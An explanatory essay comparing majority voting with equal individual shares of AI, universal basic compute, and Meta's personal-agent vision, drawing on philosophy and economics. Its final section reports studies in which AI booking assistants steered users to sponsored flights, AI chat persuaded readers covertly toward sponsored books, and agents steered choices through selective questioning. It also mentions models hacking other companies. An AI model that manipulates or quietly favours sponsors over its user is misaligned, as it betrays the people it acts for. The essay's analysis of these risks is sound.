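# Equal shares of AI for every person as an alternative to voting on it together

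## Voting on AI together or dividing it into equal shares

The public can share control over artificial intelligence (AI) in two ways. Under *pooled control*, everyone has an equal vote on one decision that binds them all, as in a referendum. Under *divided control*, each person directs an equal share of a resource without needing the others' agreement, as heirs can after splitting an estate.

People can divide AI into shares because they can measure and divide the computing capacity it runs on. This capacity, called *compute*, comes from specialised chips. Developers use it to train AI models, which means adjusting them on large amounts of data, and then to run them. *Here's How To Share AI's Future Wealth*, by the researchers Huang and Manning, describes compute as a scarce resource over which countries compete. A running model reads and writes text in *tokens*, small units that are often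 a short word or a piece of a longer one, and companies meter the use of a model by counting them. A share of AI can therefore be a number of hours of chip time or a number of tokens. It can also be an *AI agent*, a system that carries out a task in many steps, such as comparing fares, booking a ticket and writing to the hotel, whereas a simple chatbot only answers questions. A *personal agent* acts for one person and follows that person's goals.

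Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has imagined everybody getting a slice of a future model's compute, as TechSpot reported. In Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, the company's head, Mark Zuckerberg, promised everybody a personal agent. A third possibility is to give people equal rights to use the same models.

### A hundred people and one stock of AI

Suppose a hundred people jointly own 100 hours a day of AI time on a cluster of chips. Sixty want to use it to look for new medicines and forty want to use it to make art. Under a majority vote, medicine gets all 100 hours. If each person directs one hour a day, medicine gets 60 and art gets 40.

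Voting on the proportion instead would not help the forty. If sixty people want medicine to have 100 hours and forty want it to have 0, a majority prefers 100 to any lower figure, so medicine still gets all the hours. More generally, when voters prefer figures closer to their own favourite, majority rule selects the median favourite, the one in the middle when all of them are put in order. Equal shares produce the mean, provided that each person splits their own hour in the proportion they would like for the whole. The median and the mean differ widely when opinion is polarised, as it is here, but they are equal if all hundred people want the same 60–40 split.

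People can receive equal shares of the money AI earns without each controlling a share of the AI. A bill that the American senator Bernie Sanders introduced in 2026 combines equal payments with something much closer to pooled control. According to Android Authority, in *US senator thinks AI companies should be paying you thousands*, the bill would give the public a 50% stake in the largest American AI companies through a one-time tax on their stock. Seven commissioners, picked by the president and confirmed by the Senate, would manage the resulting fund of about $7 trillion and could block decisions that hurt the public. A first dividend of 5% would pay everyone in the country about $1,000 a year, but individuals would not direct any of the chips. Huang and Manning address this gap by calling for "genuine power-sharing" on top of profit-sharing. Among other things, they suggest treating compute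 as a public utility, with basic allocations for all citizens and organisations.

### Impact and influence

In his 1987 article *What Is Equality? Part 4: Political Equality*, the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin distinguished two ways to measure the power that an equal vote gives a person. As he restated the distinction in *Equality, Democracy, and Constitution* three years later, a person's *impact* is the difference they can make alone, by their own vote or choice. Their *influence* also includes the difference they can make by leading or persuading others to choose as they do.

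Equal votes equalise only citizens' impact. If a censor silences one citizen and lets another publish freely, or if one is rich enough to control a newspaper and the other is not, each still has one vote. Their impact is the same, but hardly anybody would say they have equal power. Dworkin therefore concluded that equal impact is too weak a standard to explain why democracy requires free speech as well as the vote.

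Equal shares change what influence can achieve, though they do not equalise it either. If a gifted speaker among the forty art-lovers wins over nine of the sixty, the vote is 51 to 49 for medicine and she has gained nothing. If she wins over eleven, the vote is 51 to 49 for art, and all 100 hours go to art. When people hold equal shares, each person she wins over adds one hour for art, and there is no threshold at which a few more converts would shift all 100.

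Dworkin also compared power vertically, between citizens and officials. Equality among citizens is worth little by itself, since the subjects of a dictatorship are equal in having no political power. Yet any representative government gives officials far more impact than the people who elect them. Sanders' seven commissioners would each have a vote on the public's stake in AI, while an ordinary citizen would vote for some of the politicians who choose the commissioners. Divided control removes the officials' power over how people use their own shares, but not the power of whoever runs the data centre.

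Dworkin thought people should not aim at equal influence. On his account, a Rockefeller's political influence is objectionable because the fortune behind it is unjust. Even if wealth were fairly distributed, some people would still sway more opinions than others because they had studied harder, cared more about politics or led lives that their neighbours admired. Anyone who aimed at equal influence would have to count this as a defect. Dworkin called it a "pointless minuet of deference" for citizens to hold back for fear of convincing too many people.

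Dworkin's later work offers some of the best philosophical support for dividing AI into equal shares. *Why Egalitarian Distributive Justice Needs Equal Suffrage* (Li, 2022) reports that in *Sovereign Virtue* (2000) Dworkin denied that people with a just share of resources have any further claim, on grounds of equality, to equal political power. Equal votes would still be worth keeping because, by historical accident, people take them to declare that all citizens have equal standing. Dworkin was writing about resources in general, so an equal share of compute in an otherwise unequal society would not meet his condition.

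### The case for dividing

An equal share gives a person certain control over a small part of the AI's time, whereas a vote gives them a small chance of deciding how all of it is used. If one of the forty people who prefer art switches to medicine, the vote goes from 60–40 to 61–39 and the outcome stays the same. Under equal shares, one hour moves from art to medicine. Which system a person should prefer depends partly on what they want to do. One hour is plenty for someone who wants help with a poem, but nearly useless to someone whose vaccine project needs ninety.

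The certainty matters most to people who expect to lose. If the same sixty people outvote the same forty every day for ten days, art gets none of the 1,000 hours; with equal shares it gets 400. JURIST's *Vote With Your Feet* (2020), a commentary on that year's American election, said that whatever the result, many millions of people would dread government by a party they hated and feared. Defenders of voting can answer that majorities shift, and that a group that loses on medicine today may win on music tomorrow or trade its support for a concession. That is a good answer where people divide differently on different questions, but it doesn't help a minority that loses every time.

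In *Capitalism and Freedom* (1962), the economist Milton Friedman likened the market to proportional representation (quoted in Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day…*, 2012). Each man can vote for the colour of tie he wants and get it, whatever colour the majority favours. In a market, however, a rich man has more such votes than a poor one. Equal shares of compute would keep the variety and remove that inequality, at least at the start. In his essay for Meta, Zuckerberg makes a related argument about values. Because people's values conflict, he argues, any single superintelligence (an AI far beyond human ability) would have to put some people's values ahead of others', so it could not be benevolent to everyone. His own plan combines a free version with an auction for extra compute, which would provide wide access but not equal shares. His argument does not depend on that plan, however, and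 it applies just as well to a single AI whose values a majority had chosen.

Dividing AI into equal shares may also lead people to choose more carefully. Ilya Somin, a law professor at George Mason University, makes this argument about what he calls foot voting, which means choosing a government by moving to the place it governs, or choosing a school, product or church in private life. Somin (2015), in *Democracy, Foot Voting, and the Case for Limiting Federal Power*, reasons that voters gain almost nothing by studying the issues, because each has only about a 1 in 60 million chance of deciding an American presidential election. Economists call the reasonable decision not to study them *rational ignorance*. Somin cites surveys suggesting that many voters are indeed uninformed. Shortly before the 2014 congressional elections, only 38% of Americans knew which party controlled the House of Representatives.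 In 2010, when most voters named the economy as their chief concern, two-thirds did not know that it had grown over the past year.

Somin also doesn't expect much from the minority who follow politics closely. Many of them are like sports fans, who enjoy cheering for their side and suspect the referee whenever a call goes against it. Although they know more than other voters, they weigh the information less fairly. Someone buying a television, by contrast, gets the set they pick, so they have a reason to learn about it beforehand and to listen when somebody tells them they are about to make a mistake.

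Somin's television example appeals to the audience's own experience, and he offers history as firmer evidence. Millions of African-Americans left the segregated South although most had very little schooling and the southern state governments tried to keep them ignorant of conditions elsewhere. Their migration shows how much people can learn when a decision is theirs to make. But these families were deciding where to spend their lives, and they themselves would bear the consequences. A decision about an hour of compute may matter much less, and its consequences may fall on other people. Someone who spends the hour on her own tax return has every reason to learn which model handles tax returns well. If she gives it to a cancer project along with thousands of other donors, she has almost no control over the project, and so about as little reason to study its merits as a voter has to study the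 issues. Somin's argument is therefore strongest for private uses of a share and weakens as the uses become more collective. AI shares do have one advantage over moving house, his central example. He concedes that people who move can lose their jobs and friends, whereas they can redirect an hour of compute without such losses.

### The case for voting

So far the hundred have left one another alone, but some of their choices will affect others. An *externality* is a harm or benefit of someone's action that falls on people who did not agree to it. If one person spends his hour sending machine-written messages to the other ninety-nine, they lose time deleting them. A *public good* benefits people whether or not they helped provide it, as clean air does. Suppose that all hundred rely on a program with a security flaw. If one person spends an hour repairing it, everyone is safer, so each person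 has a reason to wait for somebody else to do it.

Private deals could in principle solve both problems. The ninety-nine could pay the sender to stop, and the hundred could sign a contract to contribute to the repair. In practice, such deals run into *transaction costs*, the costs of finding the other parties, negotiating with them and enforcing the agreement. A hundred people form 4,950 pairs, and anyone whose signature is essential can hold out for better terms. A vote avoids most of these costs, because one rule against mass messages binds the sender even if he objects, and a levy of six minutes per person raises ten hours for repairs.

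Some questions also cannot be divided into shares. In one of Dworkin's examples, a town can afford either a baseball stadium or an ice hockey rink. If the right choice depends on which of them more people would use, he thought, a majority vote is the best way to find out. He called such decisions preference-sensitive. The choice between medicine and art may be one too, but the hundred can divide their hours between the two, while the town cannot usefully build half a stadium. Other questions do not depend on preferences. Majority support for capital punishment is no argument that it is right, and a majority is no likelier than anyone else to be right about it. Shares give no better guidance on these questions. If forty of the hundred believe that AI should help design a virus for anyone who asks, the permission cannot be divided so that they get forty per cent of it.

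Voting on such matters needs a justification other than accuracy, and the usual one is that people who must obey a rule should have an equal say in making it. Li builds on this in reply to Dworkin, arguing that a voting system differs from a convention such as wearing black to mourn, where another colour would express respect equally well. If some citizens had more votes than others, different laws would probably pass, and the state would enforce them on everyone. Citizens can therefore demand a moral reason for how a constitution allots votes, and the fact that people see the allotment as a symbol is a weak one. This is a serious difficulty for replacing equal votes entirely with equal shares, because a person with a fair share of compute must still obey the rules about how shares may be used. But coercion alone shows only that unequal votes need a defence. To show that no defence succeeds,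 Li adds that people have an interest in being equal authors of their political community.

Philosophers have not settled how strong that interest is. In *Democracy and Social Equality*, Cox (2022) writes that an equal opportunity to influence political decisions appears necessary for the members of a society to relate to one another as equals. This standard requires more than giving each person one vote. In *Having enough of a say*, Bengtson and Nielsen (2025) compare the view that everyone should have an equal say with the rival view that everyone should have enough of a say. A society that accepted the rival view could give some people more votes than others on the rules for AI, as long as everyone still had enough of a say.

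Supporters of individual choice generally leave room for voting as well. In *How Foot Voting Enhances Political Freedom*, Somin grants that democracy is better than dictatorship or oligarchy. In The Volokh Conspiracy's *Does effective foot voting depend on ballot box voting?*, he reports federalism scholar Rick Hills's objection that foot voting cannot work well without major help from the ballot box. Friedman called government essential as a forum for settling the "rules of the game", as OnTheIssues' *Milton Friedman in Capitalism and Freedom* records. Equal shares of AI need such rules before anyone receives compute. Somebody has to decide how large a share is, whether children receive one and whether its holder may sell it, and individuals cannot settle these questions by each choosing separately.

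## Universal basic compute: an equal slice of computing capacity

Universal basic compute is a proposal to give every person an equal share of AI computing capacity to use, sell or give away. The name is modeled on *universal basic income*, a regular, unconditional cash payment to everyone.

### How the idea developed

Zhu, a law scholar in Shanghai, proposed an early version in *The Case for Universal Basic Computing Power* (2023). Everyone in the world would get free access to a set amount of computing power, but only for AI research and development. Zhu also wanted people who did not already know how to do such research to use it, so it would come with datasets, ready-made models and simple tools for combining them. All of this would work on a phone, with games and animations to help beginners.

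Two common complaints about basic income are that it raises prices and discourages work. Zhu thought free compute would avoid both. People benefit from compute only if they use it, so a free supply would encourage them to be active. This argument depends on the limits Zhu placed on the grant. If people can sell their compute, they can live on the proceeds without building anything, and both complaints would apply.

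Altman dropped those limits. On the All-In podcast in May 2024, he imagined people getting a slice of compute from GPT-7, a future OpenAI model, that they could use, resell or donate to cancer research. They would get "not dollars" but part of the productivity, according to the extract in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Sam Altman Wants AI in the Hands of the People*. He had already tested cash payments in a basic income trial that, TechSpot reported, paid more than 3,000 people between $50 and $1,000 a month.

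Altman was less committed to the idea in his February 2025 essay *Three Observations*. He listed a "compute budget" for everyone on Earth among the strange-sounding ideas that OpenAI was open to, but added that making AI as cheap as possible might have the same effect. He explained why he preferred lower prices in the interview transcribed in Rev's *Altman speaks at BlackRock's US Infrastructure Summit*. If compute is scarce, he said, either the price rises and it goes to rich people, or society centrally plans its use, which he thinks almost always goes badly. He would rather "flood the market". Equal slices are another way to handle scarcity, in which a central body sets the size of each share but the holders decide how to use it.

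Altman put numbers on the idea in a July 2025 interview with the comedian Theo Von. *Sam Altman's Most Honest AI Interview Ever Is Wild* (Harvey, 2025) summarises what he called a "crazy idea", which was to divide part of the world's AI capacity, measured in tokens, equally among everyone on Earth. In the example that Moneywise reports, AI produces 20 quintillion tokens a year, of which 12 quintillion go to the ordinary capitalist economy and 8 quintillion are shared among 8 billion people. Rude Vulture's *Sam Altman explains how people will generate wealth if AI does everything* quotes him as concluding, "Everybody gets one trillion tokens." But 8 quintillion divided by 8 billion is one billion, so his figure was a thousand times too high.

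By 2026 compute had become one option among several. According to the newsletter writer Weeks, Altman said he no longer believed in basic income as much as he once had, and proposed "collective ownership that could be in compute or in equities". OpenAI chose equities in its April 2026 policy paper, proposing a public wealth fund that would invest in AI companies and others and pass the returns on to citizens, according to Fanatical Futurist's *OpenAI has a new plan to replace UBI with a soverign AI* (2026). Citizens would receive money but would not direct any AI, much as under Sanders' bill.

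### Chips, minutes, tokens or money

A slice of compute, a number of tokens and a share of productivity give their holders quite different powers, though Altman has spoken of them as if they were much the same.

People who own the chips themselves can run any model they have the right to run, train a small one, rent the chips out or sell them. They also have to pay for electricity, repairs and replacements for outdated chips. Since there are far fewer chips than people, hundreds of strangers would own each chip together and would need a rule for sharing it, most obviously taking turns.

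If people take turns using a chip, each person has a claim on running time, say two minutes a day. The government or a company could grant this claim directly and pay for the electricity. Holders would still choose which model to run, and would benefit whenever someone found a way to get more work out of the same two minutes.

A token allowance is narrower. Someone with 10,000 tokens a day for a particular model can ask it whatever they like, but they can't train a model or use the tokens with a rival company, and the model's operator decides which requests to refuse. The allowance also has to specify the model, or the operator could supply the cheapest one. Altman's slice of GPT-7's compute would be close to a token allowance, because it reserves capacity for a single company's product.

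Finally, a claim on revenue pays the holder part of what the chips earn. It may be worth more than any of the others, but somebody else decides how the chips are used.

Basic income differs from all of these in that people can spend it on anything, including compute. Song (2026), in *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition*, restates the usual economic argument that cash leaves people at least as well off by their own judgment, because they can buy the same AI services the government would have given them or something they want more. The argument assumes that their choices don't harm others and that they have no trouble sticking to their plans. Song also finds that if the aim is for everybody to use at least a certain amount of AI, providing the services directly is the cheapest way to achieve it, because people would spend some of the cash on other things. The right to resell makes universal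 basic compute close to cash. The remaining difference is in risk, because the value of a slice rises and falls with the price of compute.

*Universal basic capital* gives everyone equal shareholdings. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, survey several versions, including a public fund that would take a portion of large companies' stock-market value and issue equal "supershares". Equal shareholdings grow with the economy's capital, while a basic income stays the same until a legislature raises it. Growiec and colleagues think these holdings should not be transferable, whereas Altman's slices can be sold from the start. Shareholders in an AI company profit from its software and brand as well as its chips, but they cannot use the chips for their own projects.

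### How much one person would get

A chip can run for 1,440 minutes a day, and the world has about 8.3 billion people. If all chips were equally fast, ten million AI chips would give each person about 1.7 minutes on one chip per day, and 20 million would give about three and a half. Real chips differ in speed, so an actual scheme would first have to convert them into a common unit.

Token counts give a better idea of what a share could do. Thompson (2026), an AI analyst who tallies token use, puts Google's total at 3.2 quadrillion tokens a month in May 2026. Divided equally among everyone alive, that is about 386,000 tokens a month, or 12,900 a day (roughly 10,000 words). In remarks quoted in MBI Deep Dives' *Sam Altman's Explanation*, Altman suggested a much lower number for an AI company, 10 trillion tokens a day, which would give 8 billion people 1,250 each. He called his numbers horribly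 rough, and he counted only what the most advanced models generate, whereas Google's total probably includes the text its models read. Google is also only one company, and if the world's total were ten times Google's, each person would have 129,000 tokens a day.

These shares are currently worth little money. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman admits AI token costs are becoming a huge*, the software developer Peter Steinberger's team spent $1.3 million in one month on 603 billion OpenAI tokens, or about $2.16 per million. At that price, an equal share of Google's tokens would be worth just under three cents a day, or ten dollars a year. By comparison, the smallest payment in Altman's cash trial was $50 a month. The billion tokens a year implied by Altman's example would be worth about $2,200, and the trillion he mentioned more than $2 million. But his example assumes that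 the world produces 520 times as many tokens as Google handled in May 2026, and today's price is unlikely to hold after such an increase.

With 12,900 tokens a day, a chatbot could answer a dozen short questions, if each question and its answer took 1,000 tokens. An agent would use up the allowance faster, because it normally rereads its earlier work at every step. If each step adds 1,000 tokens, the agent handles 1,000 at the first step, 2,000 at the second and so on, for a total of 10,000 after four steps. It would run out during the fifth, perhaps after comparing some fares but before booking the ticket. With a billion tokens a year, or 2.7 million a day, the same agent could take 73 steps. Developers can reduce the computation needed for rereading by storing some earlier results, but agents remain heavy users. OpenAI's *Building abundant intelligence* reports that agents in the company's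 Codex program account for 99.8% of the tokens its staff generate each week. OpenAI's top user uses about 100 billion tokens a month, Altman says in Axios' *Sam Altman dishes on OpenAI's top token user* (2026). That equals the shares of about 260,000 people in Google's total.

Falling costs could change these sums quickly. In *Three Observations*, Altman claims that the cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold every 12 months. If that continued, and if all of it came from getting more work out of the same chips, a fixed number of minutes would yield ten times as many tokens of the same quality after one year and a hundred times as many after two, raising the 12,900 a day to 1.29 million. A fixed number of tokens would still do the same work, but after two years they would sell for only a hundredth of the old price. It therefore matters a good deal whether a law promises minutes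 or tokens. But even the minutes would not bring in more money, because they would yield a hundred times as many tokens, each selling for a hundredth as much.

### Whether compute would keep earning money

Low compute prices benefit people who use their slice but hurt those who live on the income from selling it. Two papers from September 2026 examine whether owners of compute can expect a lasting income.

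Growiec and colleagues expect nearly all income to go to the owners of physical capital, including chips and robots, once AI can do every essential task. In their model, producing goods takes both this capital and thinking, which can come from people or AI, and neither is much use without the other. As long as some essential tasks need people, human thinking is scarce and wages keep a stable share of income. Once AI can do all the tasks, thinking becomes plentiful because owners can copy the software onto any suitable machine. Physical capital is then the scarce input, so its share of income approaches 100%, while the shares of human work and AI software approach zero.

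In such an economy it would matter a great deal who owned the machines, and ownership is now concentrated. Economists measure concentration with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everybody has the same amount and 1 when one person has everything. For the United States, Growiec and colleagues cite values of 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and over 0.9 for publicly traded shares. In their fully automated economy, equal holdings of all capital would make incomes equal. Equal holdings of compute would reduce inequality less, since compute is only a part of capital and robots might turn out to be scarcer than compute. The model also assumes that AI stays under human control and that its owners keep their property.

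Song is less confident that chips will stay valuable. Suppose the output of AI services equals *A* × √(*K* × *Z*), where *K* is the number of chips, *Z* is the amount of all other inputs, and *A* measures how good the technology is. Under competition, chip owners then earn as much as the suppliers of the other inputs. If people want 100 units of output, there are 100 chips and *A* is 1, the services need 100 units of other inputs. At a price of 1 per unit, those suppliers earn 100, and so do the chip owners. If *A* rises to 10, the services need only one unit of other inputs, and the chip owners earn 1. They lose 99% of their income even though the number of chips hasn't changed, because better technology meets the same demand with far fewer other inputs.

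The owners' income lasts if the chips put a hard limit on output and people want more than that. Buyers then bid up the price until demand matches supply, and the owners keep the difference between price and cost. In Song's simulations, the owners' income falls from 64 to almost nothing when demand is fixed, but rises from 446 to 607 when the chips limit output. The units are invented, so only the direction of each change is meaningful. Song used generative AI heavily for the derivations and says the proofs still need a final check by hand, though the small example above is easy to verify.

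The papers reach different conclusions about chips mainly because they treat demand differently. In the model by Growiec and colleagues, output grows without end and always needs more machines, while in Song's model owners lose their income when demand stops growing. Altman thinks lower prices lead to much more use. If the price of tokens fell tenfold and people used twenty times as many, they would spend twice as much. His customers' complaints in 2026 about the cost of tokens suggest that people want more AI than they can comfortably afford. But a shortage in the middle of a building boom is weak evidence of what chips will earn once the data centres are finished, and neither paper tests its predictions on real markets. Anyone who planned to live on a slice of compute would need demand to outrun supply for decades.

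A government could also protect the income from compute by keeping compute scarce. Growiec and colleagues discuss a plan by Larsen and others under which countries would cap the production of chips and robots, auction permits to build them, and pay out the proceeds as a "Citizen's Dividend".

Song points out that equal compute may not make living standards more equal, because people's access to scarce things, such as a house in a good location, depends on everything they own. If one woman owns chips and her neighbour owns an equally valuable piece of land, dividing the chips between them leaves the neighbour richer. Song's simulations show the same effect when people divide the land instead. This case may be unusual, since Growiec and colleagues expect the people who own most of the AI to own most of the other capital too. If so, dividing compute would narrow the gap.

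### Citizens or customers

Critics object that universal basic compute would turn citizens with a claim on the state into customers of an AI company. Weeks warns of "corporate dependency" and argues that real redistribution requires public legislation and progressive taxes. A Slashdot commenter compared Altman's interest in the idea to the farm lobby's interest in welfare programmes that buy food. If a government paid OpenAI to supply everybody with tokens, the company would have a guaranteed market, and people who disliked its service could not vote out its managers the way they can vote out a government that cuts their pensions. Even Zhu, who wanted the scheme to empower people, expected the large cloud platforms to use it to introduce users to more sophisticated commercial products.

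Fanatical Futurist objects to OpenAI's wealth fund because people need healthcare, food and housing whether or not AI companies are doing well, and most rich democracies already provide much of this without AI. The same objection applies to compute.

Supporters can reply that property makes people less dependent. Someone who lives on benefits has to satisfy officials, while someone who owns a thing that others want can sell it to the highest bidder without having to explain themselves. Altman told Von that monthly payments would not be good for people, and that he would want a share in something that grows. Zhu compares free computing power to the room of one's own that Virginia Woolf thought a woman needed in order to write. But Woolf also wanted her to have five hundred pounds a year, and a slice that sells for ten dollars brings in too little to make anyone independent.

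The reply is much stronger when the slice is running time than when it is a token allowance that only one company accepts. People with a right to running time could sell it to any buyer or use it to run any model, so they would not depend on a single company. The token allowance gives them little of this freedom even if they may sell it, because every buyer has to deal with the same company, which could retire the model, change its terms or close an account. A legislature could prevent this by granting running time instead of tokens and requiring data centres to run whatever lawful model the holder chooses. It could also pay for the scheme out of progressive taxes, as Weeks would want.

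## A personal AI agent for every person

A personal agent represents its user. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026), a test for AI agents that negotiate for people, takes its standards from the law of agency, in which an *agent* acts for a *principal*. The agent must be loyal, which in the test means never committing the principal to terms worse than the limit she has set. It must also stay within the authority she gave it, keep her secrets, make no false claims in her name and keep trying when the other side stonewalls. If a tenant tells her agent that she can pay at most $1,500 a month, for example, the agent may not sign a lease for $1,550 or let the landlord learn her limit.

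An agent could negotiate for the tenant, whereas a chatbot could only advise her and a share of compute would give her only raw capacity. But an agent that knows her limit and signs her contracts could also act against her interests, which compute alone cannot do. Agents also have no fixed size. One person's agent may run on a better model and work ten times as long as another's, so promising everyone an agent does not guarantee equal shares.

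Meta launched a personal AI agent called Muse in the United States on 8 September 2026. It can fill out forms, manage email, book travel and shop, according to NDTV Profit's *Zuckerberg Says Meta's New Muse Wearables Bring 'Personal Superintelligence' Within Reach* (2026). Meta says Muse can also negotiate for its user, as Kantra (2026) reports in *Meta wants you to trust Muse*. Most people pay nothing, but TechRepublic's *Meta Launches Muse AI Agent to Run Errands, Book Travel, and Shop* lists two larger plans at $20 and $100 a month.

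### Zuckerberg's argument

Zuckerberg made his first promise of this kind in Meta's *Personal Superintelligence*, a letter of July 2025. He wrote that people have always made progress by pursuing their own aspirations, and he accused others in the industry of wanting to automate all valuable work and leave humanity on a "dole". The letter treated safety as a separate matter from spreading AI widely, and as a reason to be careful about which models Meta made public. *The Future is for Everyone*, published on 10 August 2026, made wide distribution the plan for safety.

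Zuckerberg's new argument starts from the claim that no single superintelligence could be benevolent to people whose values conflict. But people and institutions with competing interests check one another, as they do in a democracy. He concludes that the safest course is to give everyone a superintelligent agent that shares their own goals.

People's values conflict, but whether a single AI must therefore fail some of them depends on what it does. An AI that decides whether schools teach religion will disappoint somebody. But an AI could also work like a public library, which lends a bishop and an atheist the books each of them asks for. Muse is closer to the library, since one model, Muse Spark, powers everybody's agent, according to Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026). Zuckerberg's reasoning therefore counts against one AI that imposes its values on everyone, but not against one that serves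 everyone. A shared model is still a weak safeguard in one respect, because if it has an unnoticed bias, every agent has the same bias, and a million agents do not provide a million independent checks. Zuckerberg accepts part of this point when he says that several leading companies, with models that have different values, would improve the balance.

The claim that competing interests check one another holds best when the competitors are fairly well matched and have to obey common rules. For example, a court can overrule a minister because officials will carry out its judgment. Zuckerberg does not want everyone to be equally matched. In his essay for Meta, he writes that those who defend society against criminals must always have more power and resources than the criminals, including more compute. He wants a balance in which nobody can dominate everyone else and the police are stronger than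 criminals. That balance might result from equal shares of AI or from very unequal ones.

Competition also doesn't require giving everybody an AI, since a dozen companies or two hundred governments would compete with one another too. Zuckerberg answers that a small group with this much power would treat everyone else worse, and there is plenty of historical evidence for that. But that is a reason to give the public power over whoever holds the AI, which a vote would also do.

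Finally, people can check one another through their agents only if the agents obey them. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety organisation, doubts that Meta or anyone else could control a system far smarter than people. *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* (Chan and Ortutay, 2026) reports that he pointed to recent incidents in which AI models, including Meta's, had hacked other companies.

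### Superintelligent lawyers and businesses

Zuckerberg supports the argument with thought experiments. If only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person would have an unfair advantage in court, even when in the wrong. If everyone had one, he expects justice would be fairer and more efficient than it is today, when one side often has more skill and money. Similarly, if only one business had superintelligence, it would outcompete all others, while a world in which everyone had it would be more dynamic and more broadly prosperous. He makes a similar argument about cybersecurity.

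In each story, either one party has the technology or everyone has it equally. More likely, everyone will have some and a few will have more. Users of Meta's Muse will have to pay for its most advanced models, according to Asianet Newsable's *Meta’s Muse Hits Over 10M Users Since Launch*. Búsqueda's *Zuckerberg afirma que Meta ya alcanzó “frontera” de IA* reports that Meta also plans to sell the best versions of Muse Wonder, its most powerful model, directly to businesses. A tenant with a free AI agent could well face a property company with a much better one.

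A lawsuit is a *positional contest*, in which a side's strength matters only relative to its opponent's. Suppose that the tenant and the landlord have equally good cases, and that each side's chance of winning equals its share of the total legal skill. If the tenant has 1 unit of skill and the landlord has 4, she wins 20% of the time. If both get an agent that adds 10 units, she has 11 units out of 25, and her chance rises to 44%, close to the 50% that equally good cases would justify. This is the outcome Zuckerberg describes. But if the landlord instead pays for an agent that adds 40 units, she has 11 out of 55, and her chance is 20% again, even though she has eleven times as much skill as she started with.

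The numbers are invented, and real courts are not purely positional, because some people lose by missing a deadline or never learning that they have a defence. An agent that catches such mistakes helps them however good the other side's agent is. Universal access would therefore help most in simple cases where people now have no lawyer, and least where the richer side wins by filing more motions and hiring more experts.

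*Coasean Bargaining at Scale* proposes that governments or charities supply basic agents to people who cannot afford them, much as public defenders are provided. Its author, Krier, leads a policy team at Google DeepMind but writes in a personal capacity. Under his proposal everyone would have an agent, but people with basic agents may still face opponents with better ones.

Business is less positional than litigation. If every baker in a town has an agent that cuts waste, bread gets cheaper and customers gain, even if no baker gets ahead of the others. But the bakers also compete for the same customers, and a small lead may be worth a lot. Zuckerberg says that in his own industry, where customers always want the most advanced model, "even a two-month advantage is incredibly valuable". If customers elsewhere are as demanding, the firm with a slightly better agent could take most of the trade.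 The one-person studios he imagines, designing custom toys and furniture, would do better, because their customers want something that other people don't have.

### Whether adoption would prove loyalty

Zuckerberg argues that people will not adopt agents they do not trust, and will not trust agents that act against their interests. He concludes that if billions of people use and scrutinise personal agents, "we will have solved alignment to individuals' interests".

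This reasoning works for failures that users can see, such as a hotel booked in the wrong city. It works less well when the agent gets a good result but could have got a better one. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) discusses an agent that buys an item for less than its user's maximum price, but from the more expensive of two sellers, because the agent's company has a deal with that seller. The user is happy, but the agent has breached the duty of loyalty. The paper argues that if a company gives an agent secret instructions that may conflict with the user's, it is legally the company's agent, not the user's.

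Meta's plans for Muse create a conflict of this kind. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) reports that the service carried no advertising at launch. But Engadget's *Mark Zuckerberg says Meta is 'entering a new phase' with Muse* reports that in October Zuckerberg told investors that Meta would charge businesses a fee when the agent helps them make a sale, and that shopping was the agent's most common use. Even if every shop paid the same percentage, Meta would earn more when people bought more things or more expensive ones. This gives Meta a motive to steer users, but it isn't evidence that Muse does so.

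Other models have given in to such pressure in tests. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, had 23 models act as booking assistants for a company that earned commission from certain airlines. The instructions encouraged but did not require the models to favour those airlines. Each model had to recommend either a cheap flight or a sponsored one that cost nearly twice as much. Eighteen of the 23 recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. The rates ranged from 83% for Grok 4.1 Fast to 28% for Claude 4.5 Opus. On average, the models recommended the sponsored flight 64% of the time to users who seemed well off and 49% of the time to users who seemed poorer.

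*ChatGPT Can't Sell (And That's Probably a Good Thing)* (2026) considers a general assistant with no sponsor, which may show a customer rival brands or tell her that nothing meets her requirements. This makes it a good adviser but a poor salesman. Whether an agent is loyal to its user may therefore depend less on the model than on who writes its instructions and how that company makes money.

Users are not very good at noticing. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, asked 2,012 regular readers of e-books to choose one to keep, using either a search page or a conversation with an AI. The researchers had secretly picked a fifth of the books at random as sponsored. They then varied how the system promoted these books:

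| How the system promoted the sponsored books | Readers who chose one | Average accuracy in naming the promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| AI with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| AI with instructions to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

People who noticed nothing received an accuracy score of zero. The labels helped readers identify the promoted books, but the fall from 61.2% to 55.5% could have been due to chance. Secrecy made the AI less persuasive, but it was still far more persuasive than the search page.

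The readers who talked to an AI also rated the experience more highly than those who searched. When the researchers offered a dollar in exchange for the book, both groups kept it about equally often. A company that looked only at satisfaction and continued use would have seen nothing wrong. Zuckerberg could reply that the readers had little to complain about, since the share who kept their book fell by only about five percentage points even after they learned which books were sponsored. But an e-book is a small purchase, and a slightly worse mortgage can cost thousands of dollars. People may check a mortgage more carefully, but the experiment cannot show how much that would protect them.

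An agent could also steer its user by choosing what to ask. Suppose a company earns more from a laptop that is very light but has a weak battery. Its agent asks a customer how much she cares about weight and never mentions batteries. She answers honestly, and the software recommends the laptop that best fits her answer. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) tests this method with a recommender that receives no information about sponsorship, so nothing in the final recommendation would look like a paid boost. The test was synthetic and did not measure how often real companies do this. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) finds little direct evidence on whether companies already use AI products to shape what their users want.

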